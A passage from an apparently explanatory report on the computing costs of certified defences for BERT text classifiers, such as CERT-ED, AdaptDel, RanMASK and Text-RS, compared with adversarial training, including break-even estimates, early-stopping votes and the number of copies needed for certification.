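| SpamAssassin | 13.9 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| LUN | 14.6 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

Forward passes take up nearly all of this time. The time AdaptDel needs to search for the radius can, in theory, grow with the fourth power of the radius, but Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues found that the search took less than 5% of the running time.

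A developer can skip the 4,000 extra copies on most texts, because computing the certified radius does not change how the exact vote would respond to edits. Certifying a random sample offline is enough to estimate what share of ordinary texts the classifier gets right and can certify. For 1,000 film reviews, *CERT-ED* would take about 55 minutes, and the sampling error would be about three percentage points. Only an application that must state a radius for each text needs to certify every one.

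The vote itself has to run each time the model classifies a text. On IMDB, *CERT-ED* processes about 1,500 copies a second, so 1,000 copies take about 0.66 seconds. A service that classifies a million reviews a day this way would need about eight A100s running continuously. RanMASK's copies are as long as the original text, so its timings suggest that one ordinary pass takes about 2.7 milliseconds. At that rate, an adversarially trained model would classify the same million reviews in about 45 minutes on a single A100.

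Attackers raise the defender's computing costs when they query a classifier through the defender's service. TextFooler makes an average of 1,134 queries per film review, which would require 113,400 forward passes from a smoothed classifier that runs 100 copies per query. Limiting queries per user would therefore save the defender money and hinder the attack.

Testing smoothed classifiers requires the same extra computation. Huang, Marchant and colleagues estimate that their experiments used 70 hours of A100 time for training, 250 hours for certification and 200 days for attacks. A TextFooler attack on one IMDB review averaged 12 seconds against the undefended model, 173 seconds against *CERT-ED* and 302 seconds against RanMASK, even though the smoothed classifiers used only 100 copies per query. These long running times help explain why the comparisons described earlier used small samples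 and time limits.

### A break-even example

Suppose a developer has 108,000 training texts, as in the AG News experiments, and fine-tunes BERT for three epochs. Ordinary training takes

108,000 × 3 × 3 = 972,000 forward passes.

FreeLB with 30 ascent steps takes about 29.2 million passes, 30 times as many as ordinary training and about 28.2 million more. This comparison assumes that smoothing takes no more computation to train than an ordinary model, that each copy takes one full pass, and that the developer issues no certificates. Smoothing with 1,000 copies then needs 999 more passes per prediction than the adversarially trained model, so its extra passes reach 28.2 million after about 28,000 predictions. With 100 copies, they reach that total after about 285,000 predictions.

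For T training texts, E epochs, K ascent steps and n copies, the break-even number of predictions is

N = 3TE(K − 1) / (n − 1)

Smoothing takes less total compute than adversarial training until the classifier has made N predictions, and more after that. The compute for both methods grows in proportion to that of a forward pass, so N is the same for a larger model, although each prediction takes more compute.

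Computing cost depends heavily on the number of epochs and steps. The last row of the table is for 65 epochs, the number used to train the undefended AG News model in the *CERT-ED* experiments.

| Adversarial training | Break-even, 1,000 copies | Break-even, 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 epochs, 3 steps | 1,900 | 20,000 |
| 3 epochs, 30 steps | 28,000 | 285,000 |
| 65 epochs, 30 steps | 611,000 | 6.2 million |

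A filter that handles a million messages a day would pass the 28,000 mark in about 40 minutes and the 6.2 million mark within a week. An archive that classifies 100 documents a day would take nine months to reach 28,000 and nearly eight years to reach 285,000. But the extra computation for adversarial training must be repeated whenever the model is retrained. For a spam filter that needs retraining every month, it should therefore be compared with the computation for one month's predictions.

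Two of the assumptions affect the break-even point in opposite ways. Deletion makes each copy take less computation than a full pass. On AG News, a *CERT-ED* copy took about 60% as long as a RanMASK copy, which raises the break-even point from 28,000 to about 47,000 predictions. But the base classifier may need many more epochs. *CERT-ED* trained for 100 epochs on AG News, which would take as much computation as 32.4 million forward passes if every pass were full length. That is more than the whole of the three-epoch adversarial training, so there would be no break-even point: adversarial training would take less computation from the first prediction. Shorter training texts roughly halve this figure, and a developer could probably stop sooner, since the stopping rule alone accounts for 25 of the epochs.

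### Making the vote cheaper

Shortening the copies has produced the largest measured savings in computing time. Huang, Marchant and colleagues report that *CERT-ED* is about three times as fast as RanMASK on average. The ratio is about four on IMDB and spam but only 1.7 on AG News, whose texts are already short. Deleting 90% of the words does not make a copy ten times as fast to process, probably because some work, such as preparing each batch, takes the same time whatever the length.

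AdaptDel removes a larger share of the words from long texts, which speeds up the slowest cases. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues found it 20% faster than *CERT-ED* in a controlled test on spam with 4,096 copies per email, but 23% slower in their timings of the full spam test set, which include overheads. They describe their methods as up to ten times as fast as RanMASK, but the largest ratio in the timings above is about 7.5, for AdaptDel+ on spam.

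Running copies in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation. The controlled test split the 4,096 copies into 16 batches of 256, so sixteen GPUs could process one batch each and finish in about the time of a single batch. The steps of a gradient search must run in order because each one starts where the last one ended, but a GPU can search for shifts to many texts at once.

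Using fewer copies reduces computation proportionally, but it also loosens the bounds used to compute a certificate and makes close votes less reliable. For example, when there are two labels and each copy has a 55% chance of getting the correct one, a vote of 100 copies is unreliable, while a vote of 1,000 is wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

Using a fixed number of copies wastes computation when most votes are lopsided. A developer could draw 20 copies first and stop if they all receive the same label. With two labels, the chance that all 20 receive the label with the smaller true share is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Sampling would stop at this point 82% of the time for a text with a 99% vote, but would almost always continue to the full 1,000 for a text with a 75% vote. If four fifths of the texts stop early, the average falls to 216 copies. The rule would reduce computation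 far more for spam, where votes are often nearly unanimous, than for film reviews. CERT-ED and AdaptDel use a fixed 1,000 copies and do not stop early.

### Random noise in place of a search

Some researchers use smoothing to reduce the computation needed for training. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack*, argue that robust training is slow because it searches for the worst combination of synonyms. They measured the distances between words and their nearest synonyms in an embedding space and found that most were close to the average. This suggested that random noise of about that size could replace real synonym substitutions.

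Text-RS adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of all the words in a text at once. Training penalizes the difference between the model's outputs for the clean and noisy versions. It also pulls the embeddings of synonyms together and pushes away those of other, randomly chosen words. The amount of noise for each word starts at the largest distance between that word and any of its chosen synonyms, and training can reduce it if the text becomes too hard to classify.

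This takes two forward passes and two backward passes per text, which is about as much computation as six forward passes. Ordinary training takes half as much, and FreeLB with 30 steps takes 30 times as much as ordinary training. The estimate comes from counting passes. The main experiments by Zhang, Yao and colleagues compare accuracy, not training time.

On IMDB with BERT, Text-RS had 91.2% clean accuracy, almost the same as the undefended model's 91.4%. Under BERT-Attack, its accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 35.2% for RanMASK and 34.5% for ASCC. Text-RS did at least as well as ASCC in this test, although its training takes less computation than ASCC's gradient search. The comparison did not include FreeLB++.

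Text-RS classifies a text by a vote over noisy copies and abstains when the vote is too close. Certifying a prediction against several replaced words can take very many copies. Suppose there are two labels and the noise for each word is as large as the distance to its furthest permitted synonym. Under the condition that Zhang, Yao and colleagues derive, the winning label then needs a vote share of at least Φ(√m) to be certified against m replaced words, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The table shows this share and the number of unanimous copies needed to establish it with 95% confidence.

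| Replaced words | Vote share needed | Unanimous copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 18 |
| 4 | 97.7% | 131 |
| 9 | 99.87% | 2,218 |
| 16 | 99.997% | about 95,000 |

TextFooler changed about 13 words in an average IMDB review. That many changes would require about 19,000 copies, all voting for the same label. If training has reduced the noise, the required share is even higher.

Generating the noise is unlikely to account for most of the computation, although Zhang, Yao and colleagues say it makes their method impractical for long texts. BERT needs 768 random numbers per token, while a forward pass uses about 85 million weights to process that token. The number of noisy copies, which the developer chooses, affects the amount of computation much more.
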